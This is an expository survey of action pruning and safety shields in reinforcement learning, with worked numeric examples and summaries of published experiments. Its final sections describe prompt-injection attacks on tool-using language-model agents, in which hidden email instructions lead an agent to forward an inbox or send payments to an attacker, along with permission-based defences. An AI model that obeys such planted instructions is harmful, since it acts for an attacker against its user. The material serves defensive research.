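A threshold that is too high does less harm to a well-trained agent than one that is too low. If L is 5,000 and the threshold is 5%, the pruner permits the risky action, but an agent with correct value estimates doesn't choose it. If the threshold is too low, the agent can't take the risky action even when it correctly estimates that the action is best. An agent that is still learning needs the protection of pruning more, because it may still overestimate the value of the risky action.

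### Losses that should not be traded

One reply is that some losses should not be traded against reward. Abel and colleagues let their agents take sub-optimal actions while learning but never catastrophic ones, because a catastrophe is orders of magnitude worse. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They object that a limit on average harm still permits rare disasters, and they want engineers to be able to state the conditions under which a system will never fail in a given way.

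A loss that is orders of magnitude greater than the reward is still finite, so a small enough risk can be worth taking. If the loss L is one million, the action with a reward of 10 is better than the safe action as long as its risk is below about nine in a million. A designer who rejects every such trade needs a threshold of zero, because a 1% threshold lets the agent accept a 1% risk for a trivial reward. But a threshold of zero would rule out every action for a car on a public road, since each carries some risk.

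A threshold also has practical advantages over a penalty. Designers may find it easier to agree on an acceptable probability of injury than on how many points of reward to subtract for one. If they set the penalty L at 400 when 5,000 would be right, an agent that maximises expected reward will take the 2% risk every time. An expected total also doesn't show who bears the loss, which matters when a robot's owner collects the reward and a passer-by runs the risk.

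### Too strict and too loose at once

A threshold on single actions lets small risks add up, as earlier examples showed, and it can be too strict at the same time. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross one road, with a 2% risk of a collision, and the rest of its route is free of risk. A pruner with a 1% threshold blocks the crossing, so the robot never delivers anything. On another route, each of 100 steps carries a risk of 1%. The pruner permits all of them, although the total risk is

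1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The pruner thus rejects a route with a total risk of 2% and accepts one with a total risk of 63%. A lower threshold would make the second route safer, but it would block more single steps that are worth their risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total allowed risk among the steps by relying on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The shares can therefore differ, as long as their sum stays within the total. With a total limit of 10%, designers could allow a risk of 2% at one step and 0.08% at each of the other 99, which adds up to 9.92%. To assign the 2% to the right step, they would have to know in advance when the robot will reach the road.

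### A risk budget for the whole episode

A risk budget avoids this difficulty by limiting the total risk of the episode and letting the agent take that risk where it is most useful. With a budget of 5%, the robot could cross the road whenever it got there. On the other route, it could take at most five of the 1% steps.

The pruner then has to keep an account of the risk so far. Heck and colleagues define the charge for each choice as

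probability of reaching the state × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

In an example with a 20% risk limit, an agent faces two optional 10% gambles followed by an unavoidable 10% risk. The unavoidable risk leaves 10 percentage points for the gambles. Taking the first gamble raises the lowest achievable total risk from 10% to 19%, which uses 9 points. The agent survives to the second step with probability 0.9, so the second gamble would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. Together they would use 17.1 points, so the shield blocks the second gamble if the agent took the first. If the agent declined the first, it may take the second.

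Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic because it assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path that did not occur. That assumption fails in the example of the coin toss and two rooms. Choosing the deadly action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points, to the total risk. This is just within the 50% limit, so the shield allows the agent to choose it in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in tests it permitted only the actions that a strict shield permits.

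A shield can also divide the budget between the rooms in advance. For example, it can let the agent choose the deadly action with a probability of up to 30% in one room and 70% in the other, for a total risk of at most 50%. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from an agent's recorded choices allocate the budget in a similar way, since each risky choice they permit leaves less of it for others.

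Their results for a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit show how much unnecessary blocking this can avoid. An agent that pursued its reward and ignored safety fell into the pit 12.5% of the time. That was already within a limit of 20%, so a shield did not need to block any of its actions. The table shows the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

| Limit on total risk | Strict shield | Shield built from recorded choices |
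|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 97% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 2% |

With a limit of 5%, the new shield was no more permissive than the strict one. Memory also made a large difference in some environments. In the delivery drone environment with a limit of 20%, the shield permitted 66% of choices when it could take the past into account and 24% when it could not.

Designers can also give a pruner this memory by making the remaining budget part of the state. The pruner can then permit the road crossing when the robot has 3% left and remove it when the robot has 1% left. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the state in roughly this way for finite environments whose dangers the designers can model. The method keeps the total risk within the limit throughout training and still allows the best policy that respects the limit. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann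 and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned critic, so the strength of its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

With a risk budget, the best policy may have to choose at random. Take the two actions from the first example and suppose the designers limit the total risk to 1%. They leave L out of the reward, since the limit takes its place. Always taking the risky action breaks the limit, and always taking the safe one earns 1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q, the total risk is 0.02q, so q can be as high as 0.5. The expected reward is then

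0.5 × 9.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.4

Mixing two policies averages their risks and rewards, so an agent can use up a risk budget that lies between the risks of two actions. A mixture can therefore earn more within the limit than any policy that always picks the same action. Heck and colleagues proved a related property of safe shields that can't be made more permissive without breaking the limit. If such a shield permits two probability distributions over the actions, it also permits every mixture of the two.

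A pruner that only keeps or removes actions cannot enforce such a mixture. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore adjusts the probabilities in the agent's policy. If the risky action keeps a positive probability, this is not pruning in the strict sense.

The coin toss does not make the risky action any safer. If 10,000 robots each face this choice once, about 5,000 take the risky action and about 100 have a catastrophe, compared with 200 if all of them took it. This is an improvement if the limit applies to the whole fleet. But once the coin toss selects the risky action, a person standing next to that robot faces a 2% risk, twice the limit. Randomising therefore fails if the limit is meant to protect each person in each situation.

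### Removing a bottleneck

The reward an agent loses to pruning depends more on which actions the pruner removes than on how many. Suppose a single bridge joins the two halves of a lava gridworld, and stepping onto it carries a 2% risk of slipping into the lava. A pruner with a 1% threshold removes this one action out of perhaps 1,600 on the board, and the agent can no longer reach the goal from the opposite half. If γ is 0.9 and every other move is safe, a cell in that half ten moves from the goal would have a value of about 0.39 with the bridge open, ignoring the risk of slipping. Pruning the bridge reduces the value of every cell in that half to 0.

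Closing the bridge may still be right, depending on the penalty for falling into the lava. If the penalty is 200, a 2% risk of falling reduces the expected return by 4, more than the goal's reward of 1. If the penalty is 10, the reduction is only 0.2, and an agent close to the goal should cross.

In their gridworld with slippery tiles, Pranger and Könighofer found that the threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. If the only path to the goal is too narrow for the agent to keep that distance, the threshold blocks the path, even if nobody intended it to.

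Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, give a formula for how much reward such a restriction can cost. They studied emergency stops, which end an episode without further reward when the agent leaves a permitted set of states. The set contains the states that an expert often visits. If an episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, then

loss compared with the expert ≤ H × Σ h(s), summed over all removed states

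where h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode. To see why, suppose the agent copies the expert. In an episode where the expert would not visit any removed state, the agent loses nothing. In any other episode it loses at most H. By the union bound, the probability of such an episode is at most the sum of the h(s).

If H is 100 and the removed states have a total visiting probability of 0.5%, the agent loses at most 0.5 out of a possible 100. An expert who always crosses the bridge visits it with probability 1, so removing it raises the bound on the loss to 100, which is the most the agent could lose anyway.

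Ainsworth and colleagues tested state pruning on a version of Frozen Lake, a gridworld in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it and often slides in an unintended direction. Removing the half of the states that the best policy was least likely to visit made learning much faster and had only a minor effect on the final reward. Removing more states eventually cut out some that the agent needed to reach the goal, and the reward fell further. Ten recorded expert runs were enough to choose a good set of states in this environment.

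These results describe what the agent loses when options are removed, not whether removing them makes it safer. An expert's visits show which states are useful, but a state the expert never visits may be harmless. The stop also comes only after the agent leaves the permitted set, which is too late if the state it enters is itself catastrophic.

### Pruning by value instead of risk

A pruner can also compare the estimated values of actions, which take both reward and risk into account. Abel and colleagues proved that such a pruner never removes an optimal action if its designers know roughly how good each action is. Let Q* be the true action values and Q_H the designers' estimates, and suppose no estimate is off by more than β. The pruner keeps an action a in state s if

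Q_H(s, a) ≥ (highest Q_H in s) − 2β

In the worst case, the estimate for the best action a* is β too low and the estimate for some other action b is β too high. Since b is not really better than a*, its estimate can be at most 2β higher, so a* stays within the margin. Leaving out the state, which is the same throughout:

Q_H(a*) ≥ Q*(a*) − β ≥ Q*(b) − β ≥ Q_H(b) − 2β

A similar argument limits how bad a kept action can be. Its estimate may be β too high, it may lie 2β below the highest estimate, and the estimate for the best action may be β too low:

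Q*(a) ≥ Q_H(a) − β ≥ Q_H(a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(a*) − 4β

Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below optimal. Their proof does not establish this. Q*(a) is the value of taking action a once and acting as well as possible afterwards, so 4β limits the cost of a single mistake. An agent that makes a mistake at every step can lose 4β now, 4β × γ at the next step, and so on. The correct limit is the sum of this series:

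4β + 4βγ + 4βγ² + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose a single state has two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Always taking A gives a return of 10, and taking B once and then always A gives 9.8. If β is 0.05, the designers may estimate these values at 9.95 and 9.85. The estimates differ by 2β, so the pruner keeps B. An agent that always takes B gets a return of 8, which is 2 less than if it always took A. The paper's formula limits this loss to 0.2, while the corrected formula gives a limit of exactly 2.

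The correction does not affect the proof that the pruner keeps every optimal action. An agent that learns well can therefore still find the best policy, but it may lose more than 4β before it does.

In the lava gridworld, suppose the agent is in cell 33 and the goal is three moves away, starting with a move down. If γ is 0.9, moving down is worth 0.81. Moving up or left adds two moves to the route, so each is worth 0.66. Moving right into the lava is worth −200. The pruner is certain to remove an action if its true value is more than 4β below the best. The move into the lava is 200.81 below the best, so β, the maximum error in the designers' estimates, can be as large as 50, or fifty times the reward for reaching the goal. Rough estimates are therefore enough to guarantee that the pruner removes this move, but guaranteeing that it also removes the detours would require estimates accurate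 to within 0.04.

This pruner also handles small risks differently from one that uses a risk threshold. Suppose the move down carries a 2% risk of slipping into the lava. The move is worth 0.98 × 0.81 − 0.02 × 200 = −3.2, so the detour is better. If the risk is only 0.05%, the move is worth 0.71 and is the best choice. The value rule keeps it, while a pruner that removes every action with any risk would discard it.

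The rule requires designers to assign an explicit numerical penalty to the catastrophe and estimate its probability well. If they believe the risk is 0.05% when it is really 2%, their estimate of the expected penalty is off by 3.9, and the guarantee holds only if β is at least 3.9.

### When pruning costs nothing

Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. Their filter replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. The proof assumes that the agent starts in this set and that the environment's rules do not change.

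This filter does not change any policy that never fails, so the agent can still earn as much reward as any such policy. No policy can fail while the filter is running. The highest reward with the filter is therefore the highest reward among policies that never fail. A learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment, so it still converges under the usual conditions.

This result is consistent with the example of the 2% gamble because it compares the filtered agent only with policies that never fail, which excludes the risky action. The best of those policies earns 1 in the example, and so does the filtered agent. The result also depends on the filter being as permissive as safety allows. A checker that can verify only some of the safe actions may remove one that the best policy uses.

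Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter relied on a learned estimate of safety. The other simulated each action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. Over five runs per task, the simulation filter had no violations. The learned filter had some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods used for comparison.

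Agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, agents with the simulation filter earned clearly more reward and learned faster. Oh and colleagues think this is because driving fast near the wall earns a lot of reward there, so an agent without a filter wastes much of its training on crashes. Their tasks don't test what happens when the agent has to accept some risk to earn more, since the car can do well without hitting anything.

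In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) make assumptions that rule out cases where the best action is unsafe. They call an action non-permissible if it can never be part of an optimal solution, and propose removing these actions together with the unsafe ones. They assume that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward, and consider only environments without randomness, where no action can have a 2% chance of catastrophe.

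Their conclusion from these assumptions, that an unsafe action is never optimal, holds only if continuing is worth more than failing. Suppose each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the task takes ten more steps, and failure has a reward of −2 and ends the episode. Without discounting, failing at once gives a higher return (−2) than finishing the task (−10). The problem doesn't arise in their three test tasks, where ordinary steps never have a negative reward.

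In one of these tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart. Once the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling, a rule forbids pushing the cart in the opposite direction to the fall. The agent with this rule learned the best policy within 200 episodes, while an agent without a shield had not done so after 500. In a lane-keeping task, the rule forbids steering further outwards once the car is halfway from the centre of the road to the edge. The agent learned this task in 40 episodes. Both rules are simple to write, but they remove useful actions if the reward changes. For example, a driver who earns points for speed may want to use the full width of the road in a bend.

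### Critics that mark safe states as dead ends

A learned critic can also discard good actions because it estimates their danger under the wrong policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and so avoids them and never improves. The learner could practise on them safely with an instructor who can take over in time.

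In Recovery RL, the critic estimates risk as if the task policy will stay in control, although a recovery policy takes over when the danger becomes too great. The critic therefore rates many states as dangerous because an untrained task policy crashes from them, even though a better policy could handle them. Zhang and colleagues train the critic on the recovery policy instead. An action's estimated risk is lower when the estimate assumes safer behaviour afterwards, as in the earlier example of the robot pulling a block from a stack.

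This critic can provably separate safe states from dead ends if the environment is deterministic, the recovery policy is optimal, and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. A safe state scores exactly 0 because the recovery policy can always avoid failure. A dead end scores at least γ_risk^(H−1), where γ_risk is the discount factor. If γ_risk is 0.9 and H is 10, this minimum is about 0.39, so any threshold between 0 and 0.39 separates the two. A critic trained on a poor task policy may give a safe state a score close to 1, and then no threshold can separate safe states from dead ends.

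The table compares the two methods on simulated robots that have to reach a goal without entering forbidden areas.

| Robot | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, new method | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| Car | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

For the first two robots, the new critic made the agent far less cautious and reduced violations during training. An agent without any safety method had 12,375 violations with the point robot. However, the new method was not always safer. After training, the car's violation rate was 9%, compared with 4% for Recovery RL, and the four-legged robot had more violations during training.

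The two methods also differed in how they trained the critic and in whether they kept updating it, so the table does not isolate the effect of judging the recovery policy. In another test, Zhang and colleagues at least removed differences in the task policy by adding each method's safety component to the same policy, which had learned the point-robot task without any safety method. Recovery RL's component took control on 55% of steps and the agent earned a reward of 5.5, compared with 28% of steps and a reward of 10.6 for the new component. The violation rate was 12% with Recovery RL's component and zero with the new one in 500 test episodes.

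### Avoiding abrupt interventions

Even when a safety component is right to intervene, its intervention can be more disruptive than necessary. A robot arm's fallback is often a full stop, which takes time to recover from and can be unpleasant for people nearby. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for ways to make such stops rarer without weakening the safety guarantee.

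In their system, each of the agent's actions lasts several short time steps, and the shield checks each step. It lets the robot take another step only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. An action can therefore pass the first check and lead to an emergency stop halfway through. To prevent this, their program checks the whole action, and a stop at the end of it, before the action starts. If the check fails, the program can either draw random alternatives until one passes or look for a safe position close to the one the agent was aiming for.

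On a simulated six-joint arm working next to a person, the shield alone caused an emergency stop in 2.5% of the agent's steps. Replacing rejected actions with either random alternatives or nearby positions reduced this to about 0.25%. Random alternatives caused no loss of reward and nearby positions only a slight one, even though the advance check rejects some actions that the shield would have let the robot begin. In navigation tasks with more obstacles, random alternatives worked less well because the program often failed to find one that passed the check. Searching for a nearby position still greatly reduced the number of stops, with a small loss of reward.

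Thumm and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, a penalty for each emergency stop. In a navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of stops. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding stops above everything else, and its performance on the task dropped sharply. This penalty is as hard to set as L, the penalty for a catastrophe.

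## How are actions pruned when there are too many to list?

An action mask has one entry per action, so it works only if a program can list every action. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so no list can include every value. The number of possible sentences is finite but far too large to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words.

When actions are continuous, the policy network usually outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the action from that curve. There is no separate score for each action that the program could set to minus infinity. A bell curve gives every value some probability, so an agent that aims for a steering angle of 5 degrees will occasionally draw 12, even if anything beyond 8 is unsafe. The program can sample several candidate actions and discard the unsafe ones, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did.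 Other methods shorten the list of actions, reshape the policy so that it covers only safe actions, or correct the action after the agent has chosen it.

### Turning driving into a short list

Driving researchers often let the agent choose a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, instead of a steering angle. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) masks lane changes for a truck. The mask removes a change to the left when the truck is in the leftmost lane, and a change to the right when it is in the rightmost lane. It permits any other lane change only if the truck has enough space from the vehicle ahead in its current lane and from the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. The reward also includes a safety term, so the agent learns to prefer the safer of the remaining manoeuvres.

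Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built a stricter mask in 2020. Their program computes every position that the surrounding vehicles could reach and removes any lane change that would pass through one of those positions. If no manoeuvre remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports that this system avoided all collisions on a dataset of recorded highway traffic.

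In the driving simulator CARLA, Delavari and colleagues made a list of 22 actions by combining 11 steering values, from −0.5 to 0.5, with two throttle settings. At each step, a mask removed every steering value more than 0.2 from the current one, which left at most 10 actions. They compared the masked list with the full list, a fixed list of five steering values, and a list of five adjustments to the current steering value. The target in the table is 60% of the highest average reward that any method reached.

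| Steering choices | Training steps to reach the target | Test drives completed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 values | 1.88 million | 35 |
| 11 values, with a mask | 2.75 million | 35 |
| Five fixed values | 1.41 million | 35 |
| Five adjustments | 1.02 million | 43 |

Although the mask removed more than half of the actions, it slowed learning and did not help the agent complete more drives. It did keep the car closer to the centre of the lane on most routes. The experiment does not measure safety, because the mask removed abrupt steering whether or not it was dangerous at the time.

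Lists become impractical when an agent controls many things at once. A humanoid robot with 29 joints and only five settings per joint has 5²⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁰, possible actions. A coarse list can also miss every safe action. If the only safe steering angles lie between 8.2 and 8.8 degrees, a list of whole degrees contains none of them.

### Confining the policy to a safe region

In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) kept the actions continuous and described the permitted ones as a geometric shape. For each state, a program computes a set of relevant actions, which are the safe ones in three of the four test tasks. The shape must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

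Earlier continuous masks could only give each part of the action its own range. Suppose a drone has two rotors, each with a thrust between 0 and 10, and it tips over if the two thrusts differ by more than 1. The safe combinations form a diagonal strip with an area of 19. A mask that restricts each rotor separately, for example to a thrust between 4.5 and 5.5, can cover an area of at most 1, so it loses about 95% of the safe combinations. In a similar drone task, Stolz and colleagues often could not find a suitable pair of ranges.

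They proposed three masks. The ray mask pulls every proposed action a towards the centre c of the safe set:

safe action = c + (d_safe / d_all) × (a − c)

Here d_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of a, and d_all is the distance from c to the edge of the full range in the same direction. If a car can steer from −30 to 30 degrees and 0 to 20 is safe, c is 10. If the agent proposes −10, d_safe is 10 and d_all is 40, so the car steers at 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 5 degrees. If the agent proposes −30, the car steers at 0. Each proposal leads to a different safe action, and the agent can still reach every safe action. Stolz and colleagues proved that the policy gradient has the same form as without the mask, so standard PPO can use it unchanged.

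The generator mask describes the safe set with a centre point and several fixed arrows. The agent outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each arrow, and the program adds the scaled arrows to the centre. For the two-rotor drone, the centre could be (5, 5), with one arrow (4.5, 4.5) that changes both thrusts together and another (0.5, −0.5) that changes the difference between them. The thrusts then never differ by more than 1, whatever two numbers the agent outputs. This shape covers 18 of the 19 units of safe area.

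The distributional mask is the closest equivalent to a mask on a list. It cuts off the bell curve outside the safe set and scales up the rest:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / P_safe if a is in the safe set, and 0 otherwise

P_safe is the probability that the original distribution assigns to the safe set. When an action has several parts, there is no simple way to sample from the distribution restricted to that set, so the program finds each action by taking a long random walk inside it. The gradient of P_safe was too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of the updates.

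Each method was trained ten times with PPO. The masks were compared with ordinary PPO and with a component that replaces each forbidden action with a random permitted one. The table shows average returns after training.

| Method | Navigation around an obstacle | Drone, two controls | Drone, four controls | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
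| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

All the masks did better than ordinary PPO, but on the drones they were no better than random replacement. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the safe set is not too small. On average, the safe set covered 70% of the possible actions in the navigation task and 25% to 28% on the drones. The walking robot does not fit this explanation, because masking did much better there even though only about 8% of actions were permitted. The robot had a battery power limit, and an episode ended whenever the robot exceeded it. Ordinary PPO without the limit got slightly more reward than the ray mask, but almost always by using forbidden actions.

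On the walking robot, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long to compute as ordinary PPO, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so it has no result there. All three masks also need the safe actions to form a single connected set. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and the mask can include only one of them.

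### A safety layer that corrects the action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows how to project an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one with a few lines of arithmetic. The method is intended for physical systems, such as data centre cooling, in which a measurable quantity like temperature must stay below a limit C.

Their method first learns how actions change this quantity. If c(s) is its current value, the model predicts the next value as

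c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

where g(s) is a list of numbers, one for each part of the action, that a small neural network computes from the state. The prediction is linear in the action, so the actions that respect the limit lie on one side of a flat boundary. The nearest safe action is then straight back across that boundary:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)))

corrected action = a − λ × g(s)

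Suppose a data centre is at 24 °C, with a limit of 25 °C. Turning down cooling unit A by one notch raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and turning down unit B by one notch raises it by 1, so g is (2, 1). The agent's action is (1, 1), which turns both units down by one notch. This would bring the temperature to 27 °C, 2 degrees over the limit, so λ = 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4. Subtracting λg from the action gives (1 − 0.8, 1 − 0.4) = (0.2, 0.6), with the larger correction going to unit A because it affects the temperature more. The predicted temperature is then 24 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 25 °C.

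With several limits, the layer computes λ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest λ. This gives the nearest safe action only if at most one limit matters at a time. An agent in a corner may need to stay away from two walls at once, although corners caused no problems in the experiments.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to chase a target inside a bounded space. In the other two, it steers a spaceship to a target between walls by firing its engines. An episode ends if the ball leaves the space or the ship touches a wall. They compared the layer with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty whenever the agent comes within a certain margin of the boundary, and tried six margins for each task.

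With reward shaping, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin, and the best margin varied between tasks with no clear pattern. Agents with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on each task. They also learned fastest, and on the spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned at all. The spaceship earns a reward only when it reaches the target, so an agent that keeps hitting walls rarely gets a reward to learn from.

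The comparison somewhat favors the layer. The researchers varied the margin for reward shaping but not the size of the penalty. The layer also had the advantage of learning its model beforehand, from 1,000 episodes of random actions. The count of zero violations excludes any violations in those episodes. When each episode repeated a single action instead of random ones, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the layer worked less well.

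The layer looks only one step ahead, which is not enough for a car that needs several seconds to stop. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by starting the corrections early. For example, the ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer kept it between 0.1 and 0.9. The margin has to be at least as long as the longest stopping distance, so a system with a lot of momentum would lose much of its space to the margin.

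### When many unsafe actions become one

Projection can leave the agent without a signal to learn from. Suppose steering beyond 8 degrees is unsafe and the best angle is 5. If the agent proposes 12, 20 or 30 degrees, the car steers at 8 each time and the agent gets the same reward. An agent that proposes 20 cannot learn from small changes that it should steer less. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the action has several parts, the agent loses the signal in the direction of the correction but can still learn to move along the edge of the safe set.

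In one of the two designs compared, the projection is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only the proposed action and the reward that follows. Its critic, the network that estimates action values, learns to give 12, 20 and 30 degrees the same value because the projection turns all three into the same action. The estimate is flat across those angles, so it gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

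If the projection is part of the policy, the critic judges the executed action instead. It can tell that steering a little less than 8 degrees would be better, but the algorithm has to pass this information back through the projection:

effect of the proposal on the return = effect of the executed action on the return × effect of the proposal on the executed action

Changing the proposal from 20 to 19 leaves the executed action at 8, so the last factor is zero, which makes the product zero. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is of this type.

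Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For a class of algorithms that use a stochastic policy and estimate only the values of states, the updates are also identical. The designs differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy. When the projection is part of the policy, the slope is exactly zero. When it is part of the environment, the critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can leave a slope large enough for the agent to keep learning.

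The experiments supported this. The researchers trained a deterministic algorithm, TD3, to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor, steer around obstacles and manage a building's heating and electricity costs. The two designs did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, projection in the environment was clearly better, because several runs with projection in the policy never learned the task.

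The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w × (proposed − executed)². If w = 0.1 and the executed angle is 8 degrees, the penalty is 14.4 for proposing 20 degrees and 1.6 for proposing 12, which gives the agent a reason to steer less. When the projection is part of the policy, designers can add this term directly to the training objective, but it only moves proposals to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second critic to predict the sum of all future penalties. Its predictions also push the policy towards actions inside the safe set that make later corrections less likely.

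With these remedies, at least one version of projection in the policy matched or beat projection in the environment on all four tasks. However, projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, and these results are for the best of four values of w. The second critic worked better on three tasks, and the simple term worked better for steering around obstacles, where the best action usually lies on the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues recommend plain projection in the environment as a strong starting point for designers who cannot easily tune a penalty.

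The ray mask avoids action aliasing because it maps each proposed action to a different safe action. Unlike projection, it also changes proposals that are already safe.

### Allowed moves written into the prompt

A language model produces its answer word by word, and the action is the finished text. *VAM* (Verbalized Action Masking; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied chess, where the useful answers are few enough to list. The prompt describes the position and lists the allowed moves, and the model has to answer with one of them in a fixed notation, such as "e2e4". A program checks the answer. If the move is on the list, the model receives a score from the chess engine Stockfish. Otherwise, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

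This is a soft approximation of pruning, because training makes moves that are not on the list less likely but never brings their probability to zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rule would become a hard mask only if the penalty were infinite. The training signal also weakens as violations become rare, as it does with a safety critic.

A program could enforce the list by blocking, at each step, every word that cannot continue an allowed move. Zhang and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted to train the model on answers drawn from its own unaltered probabilities.

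The program uses the list of moves to make the model explore. For each chess position, the model gives eight answers. If none of them is the move Stockfish rates best, the program removes the moves the model has already tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. This mask removes moves because the model has tried them, so it also removes good ones.

Two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, solved more of 10,000 chess puzzles after training with VAM than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The smaller model with VAM also beat the larger one without it. The models trained with VAM made better moves in full games too. The comparison models also saw the list of legal moves, so the gain came from the repeated rounds. These results are evidence that pruning helps a language model explore, but they provide little evidence about safety. The method also needs a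 complete list of actions and a reliable way to check them, and most tasks for language models have neither.

### Limits on the tools an agent can call

A language model can write anything, but its text usually affects things outside the conversation only through tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "make a payment". There are few enough tools to list, so a program between the model and its tools can prune their use in the hard sense, meaning that a refused call does not happen, whatever the model has written. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), for example, a gateway checks every call before it runs. If the gateway refuses a call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else, much like the agent in the lava gridworld after a rejected move.

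Researchers have tested such limits mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated software, including banking and messaging, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) enforces the limits in the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. The seL4 kernel is small enough that researchers have proved by computer that certain configurations are correct, though not the one in this experiment. The agent needs a separate permission for each function. In the test, it received only the permissions its task required, although its prompt still listed every function.

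The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7% across 747 attempts. The model tried to call functions it had no permission for 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the limits and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 37 tasks, so the limits may well reduce task completion.

The agent in these tests was gpt-4o-mini, an older model, and other models may obey hidden instructions more or less often. To get a result that does not depend on how easily a particular model is fooled, Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. The limits stopped 181 of these attacks, or 73%. This figure depends on the permissions, which came from AgentDojo's own solution to each task.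 A designer who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

All the attacks that succeeded despite the limits used functions that the task required. About half of those against the model sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. A permission that covers the whole function cannot allow one payment and block the other.

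*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with rules that check the arguments of a tool call as well as the tool's name. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, "alice". A rule can permit Slack messages only to "alice". If the agent tries to follow an instruction in one of the emails to forward the inbox to an attacker, Progent blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

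A language model writes these rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. Since hidden instructions could mislead this model too, a separate program compares each new set of rules with the old one. It accepts changes that only remove permissions and asks for approval of changes that add any. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

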